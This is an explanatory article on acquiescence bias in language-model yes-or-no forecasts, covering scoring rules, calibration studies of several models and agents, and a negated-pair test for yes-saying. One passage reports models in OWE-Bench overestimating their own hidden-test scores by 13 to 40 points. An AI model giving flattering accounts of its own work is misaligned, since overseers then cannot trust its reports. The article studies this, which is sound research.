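# Acquiescence bias in language model probability forecasts, and calibration fine-tuning as a remedy

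## How is a yes-or-no probability forecast judged?

People now routinely ask language models, programs trained to predict text, for the probability that an event will happen. Researchers who compared the answers with what later happened have often found them too high on average, as if the models were biased toward yes. This is called acquiescence bias, a term from survey research for respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. One proposed remedy is calibration fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on questions whose outcomes they already know and reward probabilities that fit those outcomes. Judging either the bias or the remedy requires scoring probabilities, which is awkward because a 70% forecast can be a good one even if the event doesn't happen.

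### One question from start to finish

On 17 April 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes it as a sample from its dataset. A background text explains that SpaceX had received a launch licence three days earlier and that a frozen valve had stopped the first attempt. The resolution criteria require the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time on 30 April. In the paper's simplest prompt, a model receives these texts and the question's opening and closing dates, and must return only a number between 0 and 1. The first recorded human crowd forecast, from the day the question opened, was 0.725, and the question resolved Yes on 20 April.

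Newer set-ups give the model more evidence. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows the input for a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The input includes a prediction date of 3 December 2025, the criteria, and summaries of ten news articles from the preceding two weeks. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search an archive of dated news. For a yes-or-no question, the model returns two probabilities, one for YES and one for NO, that sum to one. Scoring requires only the model's probability for Yes and the outcome, whatever the model has read.

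### Why No is the commoner answer

Most yes-or-no forecasting questions resolve No. In the dataset of Turtel and colleagues, which draws on news events between July 2024 and January 2026, 27.0% of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions resolved Yes. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had web-searching AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolve them the following January. Of these, 436 (29.1%) resolved Yes, close to the rate of about 30% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a set of 113 Metaculus tournament questions from the second quarter of 2025, of which only 22% resolved Yes.

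This is partly because a question usually names a change and sets a deadline for it. The ceasefire question required authorized representatives of both governments to sign a written agreement within three months, and an informal understanding would not have counted. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reprints a prompt, adapted from Metaculus, that includes a reminder to the forecaster to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The question format can also produce more Nos. Halawi and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into separate yes-or-no questions, so an election with eight candidates yields one Yes and seven Nos.

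Other factors raise the share of Yes answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that newspapers report events that occurred and rarely report that something didn't happen, so questions that researchers later write from news articles tilt toward Yes. Early resolution has a similar effect. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can enter a dataset of resolved questions in 2024 only if the answer is Yes. By Paleka and colleagues' count, at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way.

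The base rate is therefore a property of the question set, and an average forecast means very little without it. A forecaster who knew nothing and had no inclination toward yes could answer 50% to all 965 of the test questions above and still overshoot the base rate by 21.5 percentage points.

### Bias, calibration and discrimination

Let $p_i$ be the forecast on question $i$, let $y_i$ be the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), and let $N$ be the number of questions. The mean bias is the average forecast minus the base rate:

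$$b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)=\bar p-\bar y$$

A positive mean bias means the forecasts are too high on average. The sign makes the measure useful here, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster who is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half has a mean bias of zero.

Calibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies at each level, so that about 30% of the events with a 30% forecast occur. It is usually shown with a calibration curve. To draw one, one sorts the forecasts into bins (Turtel and colleagues use ten of equal width) and plots a point for each bin, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the share of questions that resolved Yes on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than forecast,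 so if a forecaster leans toward yes at every level, the whole curve lies below the diagonal.

Hedging toward 50% puts the curve below the diagonal on the left, where low forecasts were not low enough, and above it on the right, where high forecasts were not high enough. The forecasting system of Halawi and colleagues showed a mild version of this pattern on their validation questions. The number of forecasts in each bin also matters, because a point based on a dozen questions can be well off the diagonal by luck.

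Expected calibration error condenses the curve into one number. With $I_k$ for the set of forecasts in bin $k$, and $\bar p_k$ and $\bar y_k$ for the average forecast and the share of Yes in that bin,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{|I_k|}{N}\,\left|\bar y_k-\bar p_k\right|$$

The absolute value removes the direction of each gap, so a model that overestimates by 15 points everywhere and one that underestimates by 15 points everywhere both have an ECE of 0.15. Dropping the absolute value and reversing the subtraction turns the same weighted sum into the mean bias. The size of the mean bias therefore cannot exceed the ECE, and the two are equal in size only when no two bins err in opposite directions. An ECE of 0.11 is compatible with any mean bias from −0.11 to +0.11, so it is not, on its own, evidence that a model leans toward yes.

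Discrimination concerns only the ordering of the forecasts. Its usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question that resolved Yes had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved No, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf 1\{p_i>p_j\}+\tfrac12\mathbf 1\{p_i=p_j\}\right)$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of questions that resolved Yes and No. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model can rank events very well and still greatly overestimate the probability of Yes.

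### Scores that combine them

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

On the Starship question, a forecast of 0.725 scores $(0.725-1)^2$, or about 0.076, whereas a forecast of 0.3 would score 0.49. A constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If that probability is $q$, the expected score of a report $p$ is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p=q$.

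The logarithmic score is also proper. In the form most of this literature uses, higher (closer to zero) is better:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score of a single forecast cannot be worse than 1, but the log score is minus infinity if an event occurs after a forecast of zero. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by clipping all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst log score to about −6.9.

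In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Suppose the forecaster uses a limited set of values, with $n_k$ questions receiving the forecast $f_k$ and a share $\bar y_k$ of them resolving Yes. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

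Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the actual Yes rates differ between the groups the forecaster has sorted questions into, so higher is better. (The term is unrelated to a question resolving.) Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster can't change. The identity is only approximate when a bin contains forecasts with slightly different values.

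Because of the uncertainty term, comparing Brier scores across question sets can mislead. The human crowd in the study by Halawi and colleagues and GPT-5 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues both had a Brier score of 0.149, but the questions differ, so this does not make the two equally skilled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set made up half of coin-toss questions and half of rare events with a 5% base rate. Someone who forecasts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. Someone who has no insight into the rare events but lowers their Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, and looks better.

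### What a constant lean costs

If three of ten questions resolve Yes and a forecaster gives 0.45 each time, the mean bias is 0.45 − 0.30, or +0.15. The squared error is 0.3025 on each Yes question and 0.2025 on each No question, and the average over all ten is a Brier score of 0.2325. A constant forecast of 0.30 would score 0.21. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the mean bias.

This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose one subtracts a constant $c$ from every forecast. The new score is

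$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-c-y_i)^2=\mathrm{BS}-2bc+c^2$$

which is smallest at $c=b$, where it equals $\mathrm{BS}-b^2$. Removing a mean bias of $b$ by a constant shift therefore lowers the Brier score by exactly $b^2$, whether or not the original forecasts were all the same. Where the shift would push a forecast below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit can only bring it closer to the outcome. The table adds three further forecasters on the same ten questions.

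| Forecasts | Mean bias | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 on all ten | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2325 | −0.658 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.611 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 on all ten | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2325 | −0.683 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 on the Yes questions, 0.30 on the No questions | +0.15 | 0.27 | 0.0750 | −0.317 | 1 |
| The same, shifted down by 0.15 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.0525 | −0.243 | 1 |

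The first and third forecasters err in opposite directions but have the same ECE and the same Brier score. The last two rank the events perfectly, and the shift again lowers the Brier score by 0.0225. The shift removes the mean bias but leaves an ECE of 0.21, because 0.65 is still too low for events that always happened and 0.15 is still too high for events that never did.

Because bias enters the Brier score squared, a model can overestimate noticeably and score only slightly worse. A mean bias of five points adds 0.0025 to the score and one of ten points adds 0.01, whereas the constant base-rate forecast in the example scores 0.21. Most of the difference between a poor forecaster and a good one usually comes from other errors. Correcting the bias also requires estimating $b$ from earlier questions, and a shift of more than twice the true bias worsens the score even if it is in the right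 direction.

With few questions, the measured bias can be a rough estimate. If questions are independent, the standard error of the mean bias is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{BS}-b^2)/N}$. For the ten questions above, it is 0.145, so a measured bias of +0.15 would be barely distinguishable from chance. For 965 questions with the same spread of errors, it is about 0.015. But real questions are not independent. A single election can decide many of them at once, as Paleka and colleagues observe, and the true standard error is then larger than the formula gives.

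### When good calibration means little

A forecaster with no insight can be perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals and a yes-or-no question for each one on whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners are elected rather than 10%, and none of the others are elected rather than 0.5%.

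The remaining measures rank the informed forecaster higher. Its Brier score is about 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the other forecaster, and its AUC is 0.98 against 0.5. In Murphy's decomposition, its reliability is worse by 0.0005 but its resolution is better by 0.0019. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score together. Reporting several measures is important for any attempt to correct a lean toward yes, because a model that learned only to repeat the base rate of its training questions would show almost no mean bias and an excellent ECE on similar questions, yet be useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

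### Acquiescence among survey respondents

Survey researchers define acquiescence bias as a tendency to choose the positive answer ("agree", "true" or "yes") regardless of what the item says. The psychologist Douglas N. Jackson gave a classic demonstration with the California F-scale, a questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes by asking people how far they agree with certain statements. Jackson wrote a second version in which every statement had the opposite meaning and gave both versions to the same people. If people had responded to the content, agreement with one version would have correlated negatively with agreement with the other. The correlation was high and positive, and Jackson concluded that many respondents were agreeing with the statements whatever their content.

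Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues applied the term "acquiescence bias" to language models in 2024. Jackson's inference depended on having the same people's answers to each statement and to its reverse, but a positive mean bias is calculated without such pairs. A model may overestimate because it agrees too readily, because it expects too much change, or because it hedges toward 50% on questions that mostly resolve No. The nearest equivalent to Jackson's method in forecasting is the negated pair, which means asking the model both whether an event will happen and whether it will not.

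## Do language models overestimate how often the answer is yes?

The claim that language models overestimate how often the answer is yes goes back to *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave twelve language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, mainly to test whether the median forecast of many models could match the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. They also noticed that the models leaned toward yes, but none of the three hypotheses they had preregistered for this experiment concerned that lean.

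### Twelve models and 31 questions

The twelve models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B-Instruct to GPT-4 and Claude 2, and three could search the internet. The researchers entered each question into each model's web interface three times within 48 hours of the question opening, so the outcome could not have been in any model's training data. They prompted each model to act as a forecaster with a strong record, consider base rates and the reasons on both sides, and finish with a number between 0 and 100. They collected 1,007 forecasts on the 31 questions, out of a possible 1,116. Most of the 109 missing forecasts were due to technical faults and refusals.

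The forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 99.5%, with a mean of 57.35%, a median of 60% and a standard deviation of 20.93 points. Of the 31 questions, 14 (45.2%) resolved Yes, so the mean forecast was about 12 points too high. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote that this bias "may be a function of the machine equivalent of acquiescence bias". They also saw another human habit in the forecasts, 38 of which were exactly 50% while none were 49% or 51%.

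Their calibration curve for all the models together showed what they call overconfidence, meaning that events happened less often than forecast. Other researchers use the word for forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100%, so the term alone does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The study's calibration index, which is the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition, does not show the direction of the error either, and nor does the ECE. The index was 0.041 for the aggregate and ranged from 0.027 (Falcon-180B) to 0.212 (Coral) for single models. Falcon-180B was the best calibrated but had a Brier score of 0.21, whereas GPT-4 had the best Brier score of the twelve models, 0.15, with a calibration index of 0.075.

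*Science Advances* published the study in November 2024 with the same figures as the preprint. Both versions use the cautious "may be" in the results section, but the wording is firmer elsewhere. The journal abstract lists acquiescence bias among the human-like biases the team observed. In the preprint's discussion, Schoenegger and colleagues describe it as present in most of the individual models.

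### What 31 questions can show

Both versions support the finding with a t-test, which divides the distance between an observed average and a comparison value by the standard error of the average. They report t(1006) = 86.20 for the comparison with 50%. The standard error of the 1,007 forecasts is $20.93/\sqrt{1007}$, or 0.6596 points, and this gives

$$\frac{57.35-50}{0.6596}\approx 11.1\qquad\text{but}\qquad\frac{57.35-0.5}{0.6596}\approx 86.2$$

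The published value therefore matches a comparison with 0.5 on a scale that runs to 100, probably because someone entered the midpoint as a proportion while the forecasts were percentages. A t of 11 would still be very strong evidence if the forecasts were independent, but each question received about 32 of them. In the extreme case, where all the forecasts on a question agreed, the 1,007 forecasts would provide no more information than 31, and t would drop to about 2.

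The choice of 50% as the comparison matters more than the slip, because the forecasts should be compared with the base rate of 45.2%. That figure rests on just 31 outcomes, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.452\times0.548}{31}}\approx 0.089$$

or 8.9 points. The gap of 12.2 points is about 1.4 times as large, which is short of the usual threshold of about 2. Had 18 questions resolved Yes instead of 14, the overestimation would have disappeared. One can be a little more generous and use the formula for the standard error of the mean bias given earlier, which takes account of the forecasters' skill. If the crowd's median forecasts, with their Brier score of 0.20, share the 12-point gap, the standard error is 7.7 points and the ratio rises to about 1.6.

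The finding of poor calibration has a similar weakness. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a positive calibration index on a small set, because the share of Yes answers in a bin of three or four questions can differ greatly from the forecast by chance. With forecasts spread as they were here, that forecaster's expected index is about $0.2K/31$ for $K$ occupied bins, or 0.03 with five bins and 0.06 with ten. Nine of the twelve models scored between 0.055 and 0.088. They may well have been badly calibrated, but the tournament had too few questions to tell how badly.

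### 568 questions answered without search

The bias has the same sign on a much larger set of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. The models had no search tool and returned only a number. Spiro reports the mean bias directly but not the base rate of the set. The standard errors in the table come from the same formula as above.

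| Model | Mean bias | Standard error | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | 0.017 | 0.115 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | 0.017 | 0.079 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | 0.017 | 0.149 | 0.182 |

The biases are four to eight times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. They are also almost as large as the expected calibration errors (ECEs), so the forecasts are off in the same direction in nearly all the bins. When a model gave a probability of about 50%, the event typically happened less than half the time.

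GPT-4o's ECE is slightly smaller than its mean bias, which is impossible when both are calculated from the average forecast in each bin. Spiro plots the observed frequencies against the midpoints of the bins, and calculating ECE from those midpoints could produce a mismatch of this size.

Leakage is a bigger concern, because the models were run in 2025 and their training data could have included many of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27.1%) on which all three models were correct and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. A leaked answer produces only a small error in either direction, so leakage should dilute a bias rather than create one, as Spiro argues. But the published Brier scores are inconsistent with the flagging rule, which limits the squared error on each flagged question to less than 0.0025. The scores for the full set and for the 414 remaining questions imply an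 average of about 0.024 on the flagged ones for both GPT-4o and Claude. The direction of the bias is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

The three models' errors were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, so they don't amount to three separate tests. Part of that correlation arises because the same outcome enters all three errors, but this also means that an unusual run of questions resolving No would have made all three models look biased. The prompt may have contributed to the overestimates too. Its template had room for the question's title and background but no separate field for the resolution criteria or the date. A model that doesn't see these details may assume that the question can resolve Yes more easily than it can.

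In Spiro's breakdown by topic, both the models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated how often the answer was yes. The breakdown covers 250 questions in five topics, and the models' average forecast was too high in every topic, from 7 points in geopolitics to 25 points in technology. Weighted by the number of questions in each topic, the models' forecasts were about 12 points too high and the crowd's about 5 points too high. On technology questions, the crowd's forecasts were also 25 points too high before ChatGPT's release, though on only 16 questions, and slightly too low afterwards, on eight. Some of the overestimation may therefore come from the questions people choose to ask, or from expectations that people and models share. The crowd was still far more accurate than the models overall, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set.

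A bias measured with one prompt may not carry over to another, and can even reverse. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were reasonably calibrated on events to which they gave less than 10%, but poorly calibrated at high probabilities. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to forecasts of about 70%. Above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Qwen-32B was nearly certain of events that occurred only half the time. However, when the prompt framed the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. These results cover only parts of the calibration curve, and a model can be too low there without being too low on average.

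### Agents that do their own research

Developers now usually build forecasters as agents, which choose what to search for and which pages to read before answering. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues tested four of them at FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents. They removed 82 of Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions because of unclear wording, doubtful resolutions or timing problems, and called the remaining set Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). The agents searched a frozen collection of web pages from before the outcomes, so the researchers could repeat the forecasts later without exposing the agents to the results.

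When FutureSearch released the dataset, it reported both the average forecast and the base rate, which are needed to tell the direction of a bias, but only for its own best forecaster. The average forecast was 29.2% and the base rate 27.3%, a mean bias of +1.9 points. (The stated totals of 385 Yes and 1,027 No omit five questions, too few to matter.) With a Brier score of 0.119, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so this bias is near the limit of what chance would produce, and dependence between questions would make the standard error larger. Liptay and colleagues list averaging several runs and recalibrating against earlier calibration curves among the methods the forecaster uses to improve on single agents. Its small bias is therefore weak evidence about the bias of a model whose forecasts are not corrected.

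For the single agents the published figures are Brier scores and their parts. The calibration part has no sign, but it does limit how large the mean bias can be. In the notation of Murphy's decomposition,

$$b^2=\left(\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y_k)\right)^2\le\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar y_k)^2$$

because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean bias can thus be no larger than the square root of the calibration term. The table applies this limit to two settings: one in which each agent did its own research, and one in which the model received research summaries and could not search.

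| Model | Calibration term, own research | Largest possible mean bias | Calibration term, summaries only | Largest possible mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 7 points | 0.015 | 12 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 11 points | 0.012 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 10 points | 0.026 | 16 points |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.003 | 5 points | 0.020 | 14 points |

These figures are upper limits, and the true biases may be much smaller. Liptay and colleagues describe the direction only in words. They write that the frontier agents' curves "sag" more than that of their own forecaster, as do those of human forecasts on Metaculus and prediction markets. A sagging curve lies below the diagonal, so the agents' forecasts were too high over at least part of the scale. If they were also too high on average, the excess was at most about 11 points when the agents did their own research.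 The biases that Spiro found for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro would both exceed that, but the two studies differ in models, questions and access to evidence, and any of these differences could explain the improvement.

Grok had the lowest calibration term of the four agents that did their own research, but the worst Brier score, because its discrimination was the weakest.

Rankings of newer models tend not to show whether the models' probabilities are too high or too low. ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks entries by a rescaled Brier score. Metaculus ranks the bots in its tournaments by how well they did against other forecasters on the same questions.

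The same goes for the leaderboard of BTF-3, FutureSearch's set of 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numeric ones from the spring and summer of 2026. Claude Opus 5 has a Brier score of 0.116, and GPT-6 Astra, run at low reasoning effort, has 0.137. While checking whether Opus 5 had seen any outcomes in training, FutureSearch looked at the questions on which it beat the other models by the most. On most of these, Opus 5 had correctly doubted that something would happen before a deadline, and the other models had presumably given the event a higher probability. This is weak evidence that the other models overestimate, at least on questions with deadlines. But large wins of this kind are easiest to find when most answers are No, and they are no substitute for an average over all 2,015 questions.

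### An audit of one agent's worst forecasts

The clearest descriptions of the opposite error come from the BTF-2 questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 did worst. Liptay and colleagues selected the roughly 5% of questions with its worst scores and the roughly 5% on which it trailed their own forecaster by the most, 130 questions in all. Expert human forecasters then read the agent's reasoning and judged most of the 130 forecasts to be high quality despite the bad scores, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. The researchers had run the agent twice and kept only errors that it made both times.

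Several of the recurring errors would make a forecast too low. The agent sometimes argued convincingly that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely, then also lowered its probability for the milder version that would have been enough for Yes. It sometimes relied on past frequencies after the process behind them had changed. In other cases it worked out a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one.

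Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes that retreat in detail. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but then dismissed the ratio as "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance, though more than two million people ended up voting.

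In a second case, the agent described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, cited a precedent, and gave adoption an 8% chance. The Council adopted such a resolution that way on 17 November. The agent also observed that escalation creates pressure for diplomacy, but gave a 10% chance of confirmed direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments. Trump phoned Maduro on 21 November.

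Schwarz compares this caution to the forecasters' adage that "things don't happen", and says that some people make money on the prediction market Polymarket by betting only on No. The adage works as a rule of thumb for a question set where 27% resolve Yes, but in these cases the agent had already found reasons to depart from it and then gave them little weight.

Not all the errors went in that direction. Schwarz's fourth example is a forecast of 85% that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% against the dollar by the end of the year. The peso lost about 5%. Liptay and colleagues present one case in each direction. The agent put the probability of a new nationwide strike by Nigerian university lecturers at 72% and then 75%, taking a union leader's threat at face value, and no qualifying strike followed. It put the probability that a Brazilian bill on the circular economy would pass at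 30% and then 35%, and the lower house passed the bill shortly before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit. The agent did not give much weight in either run to the summit as a reason for the government to hurry.

These findings don't measure the agent's average error, because the auditors started from its worst forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives 10% to 1,000 questions and 90% to another 100. It will be badly wrong about 110 times, and in about 100 of those cases an event it thought unlikely will have happened. Its worst forecasts would make it look far too sceptical, although its mean bias is zero. On any set where most answers are No, the largest errors will tend to be forecasts that were too low. An agent that overestimates how often the answer is Yes can therefore also produce the timid forecasts in Schwarz's examples. Schwarz calls them rare, and could not rule out that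 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make them too.

### Forecasts about the models' own work

Results for models released since the summer of 2026 come from a different task, in which the models forecast yes-or-no events that they had defined themselves. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models recent research papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model stated in advance what result would count as success, such as a difference of at least five percentage points, and gave the probability of that result. Other models then ran the 415 experiments.

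GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 forecast too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 forecast too low. This split follows the base rates, so it may not reflect a difference in how developers' models forecast. Among experiments that the auditors judged sound, 16% to 39% succeeded for the four models that overestimated, depending on the model and on whether a single agent or a team had made the proposal. For the two Claude models, 44% to 57% succeeded. The same split would have appeared if all six models had given middling probabilities regardless of the chance of success.

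The difference in success rates came partly from how the models wrote their conditions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, a stricter condition than requiring the central estimate to pass it. Kanke describes four proposals for the same paper that tested essentially the same idea. The reviewers read all four results as support for it, but only the three proposals that set the threshold at five percentage points succeeded. The fourth set it at eight and failed. A forecaster can therefore be right about what an experiment will show and still overestimate the probability of Yes by paying too little attention to the condition.

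A model can also overestimate its own success when there is no "yes" to agree with. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own attempt and forecast its score on hidden tests. The models were told that the hidden cases differ from those used in development and were asked for the main risk, which should have lowered their forecasts. Every model's average forecast was still too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. This looks like optimism about one's own work, which may also have raised some of the forecasts in Kanke's experiment. It cannot be acquiescence in the survey researchers' sense, because the models were forecasting a score rather than the probability of an event.

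For forecasts about world events, the best evidence of overestimation comes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering without search. Agents that did their own research in early 2026 seem to have overestimated too, but by less. The clearest cases of underestimation are the two Claude Sonnet models given a narrative prompt, at one level of the scale, and the two newest Claude models forecasting their own experiments. In every case, researchers asked about each event in only one direction, without the reversed questions that a separate 2024 study used.

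## How can yes-saying be told apart from optimism and from caution?

A positive mean bias can come from yes-saying, which adds probability to whatever event the question names. It can also come from misjudging how often such events happen, from cautious hedging toward 50%, or from optimism if most of the questions are about events people hope for. Asking about both an event and its negation can separate yes-saying from the other three causes.

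### Overestimating through caution

Suppose a model knows the true probability $p$ of every event but reports

$$r=0.6\,p+0.2$$

It reports 26% instead of 10%, 74% instead of 90%, and 50% when the true probability is 50%, so it treats the two ends of the scale alike. But if 28.5% of the questions resolve Yes, as in the test set of Turtel and colleagues, its average forecast is

$$0.6\times0.285+0.2=0.371$$

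or 37.1%. That is 8.6 points too high, with no yes-saying at all. If 71.5% of the questions had resolved Yes, the same habit would have made the average 8.6 points too low.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derived a formula of this kind for people. They assume that a person estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes in which the event occurred, and misreads each episode with a small probability $d$. If the event occurred in a share $P$ of the episodes, the average estimate is

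$$P(1-d)+(1-P)\,d=(1-2d)\,P+d$$

With $d=0.2$, this is the hedging model above. The misreadings are random and equally likely in both directions, but most episodes don't contain a rare event, so more are misread as containing it than as lacking it, and the estimate rises.

The estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 1 on average, because the two added terms $d$ offset the $2d$ lost from the probabilities. In the experiments that Costello and Watts review, people's estimates for such pairs do add up to 1 on average. With more than two possibilities, hedging inflates the total. If a model hedges as above on an election with eight candidates, its forecasts add up to 220%. A total above 100% across many candidates is therefore not evidence of yes-saying.

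### The negated-pair test

Let $q$ be the true probability of an event $A$. Let $m$ be the model's error about the event itself, and let $s$ be the probability it adds to any event that a question names. Asked about $A$ and, separately, about its opposite, the model answers

$$P(A)=q+m+s,\qquad P(\text{not }A)=(1-q)-m+s$$

and the two answers add up to

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1+2s$$

The error $m$ cancels in the sum because whatever it adds to the forecast for $A$, it subtracts from the forecast for the opposite. Optimism and misjudged frequencies both cancel this way. Hedging toward 50% also leaves the sum at 1, since $0.6q+0.2$ and $0.6(1-q)+0.2$ add up to 1. Yes-saying raises both forecasts and pushes the sum above 1, so half the excess is the size of the bias toward yes.

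Suppose a model gives $A$ a 45% chance and its opposite a 65% chance, and events like $A$ happen 30% of the time. The two answers add up to 110%. Splitting the 10-point excess evenly between them attributes 5 points of each answer to yes-saying. Without those 5 points, the answer for $A$ would be 40%, which is still 10 points too high because the model misjudged the frequency. The table shows how each error changes the forecast for an event with a true probability of 30%.

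| Error | P(A) | P(not A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying of 5 points | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Optimism of 10 points, A is welcome | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Optimism of 10 points, A is unwelcome | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Frequency misjudged by 10 points | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hedging, 0.6p + 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Yes-saying of 5 points and frequency misjudged by 10 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

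One can calculate $s$ on the day of the forecast because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Calculating $m$ requires knowing how often such events happen, and a single pair can't show which error $m$ consists of. With enough resolved questions, one can tell optimism from hedging, because optimism raises forecasts of welcome events and lowers forecasts of unwelcome ones, while hedging moves both toward 50%.

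The derivation assumes that the model adds the same amount to the probability of $A$ as to that of its opposite. If it adds 8 points to $A$ and 2 to the opposite, the test gives the average, 5. A model that hedges toward 60% instead of 50% also fails the test, reasonably, because its hedging favors yes whichever outcome the question names.

A more awkward problem is that the model may ignore the word "not". It then gives both questions the same answer, and the sum is twice $P(A)$, which is 0.6 for an event at 30% and 1.4 for an event at 70%. On a set of unlikely events, ignored negations therefore look like a bias toward answering no.

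### A lean toward no that scored well

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, ran the test on PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. They asked it about 78 events that were open on 1 August 2022 on GleanGen, a prediction market where Google employees trade a play currency, then asked again with each event reworded as its opposite.

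PaLM 2 gave the original events an average probability of 25.3% and the reversed events 60.4%. These sum to 0.856, so $s$ is about −7 points, which means the model lowered the probability of whichever event the prompt named. Correcting for this raises the average for the original events to 32.5%, almost the same as the market's 32.8%.

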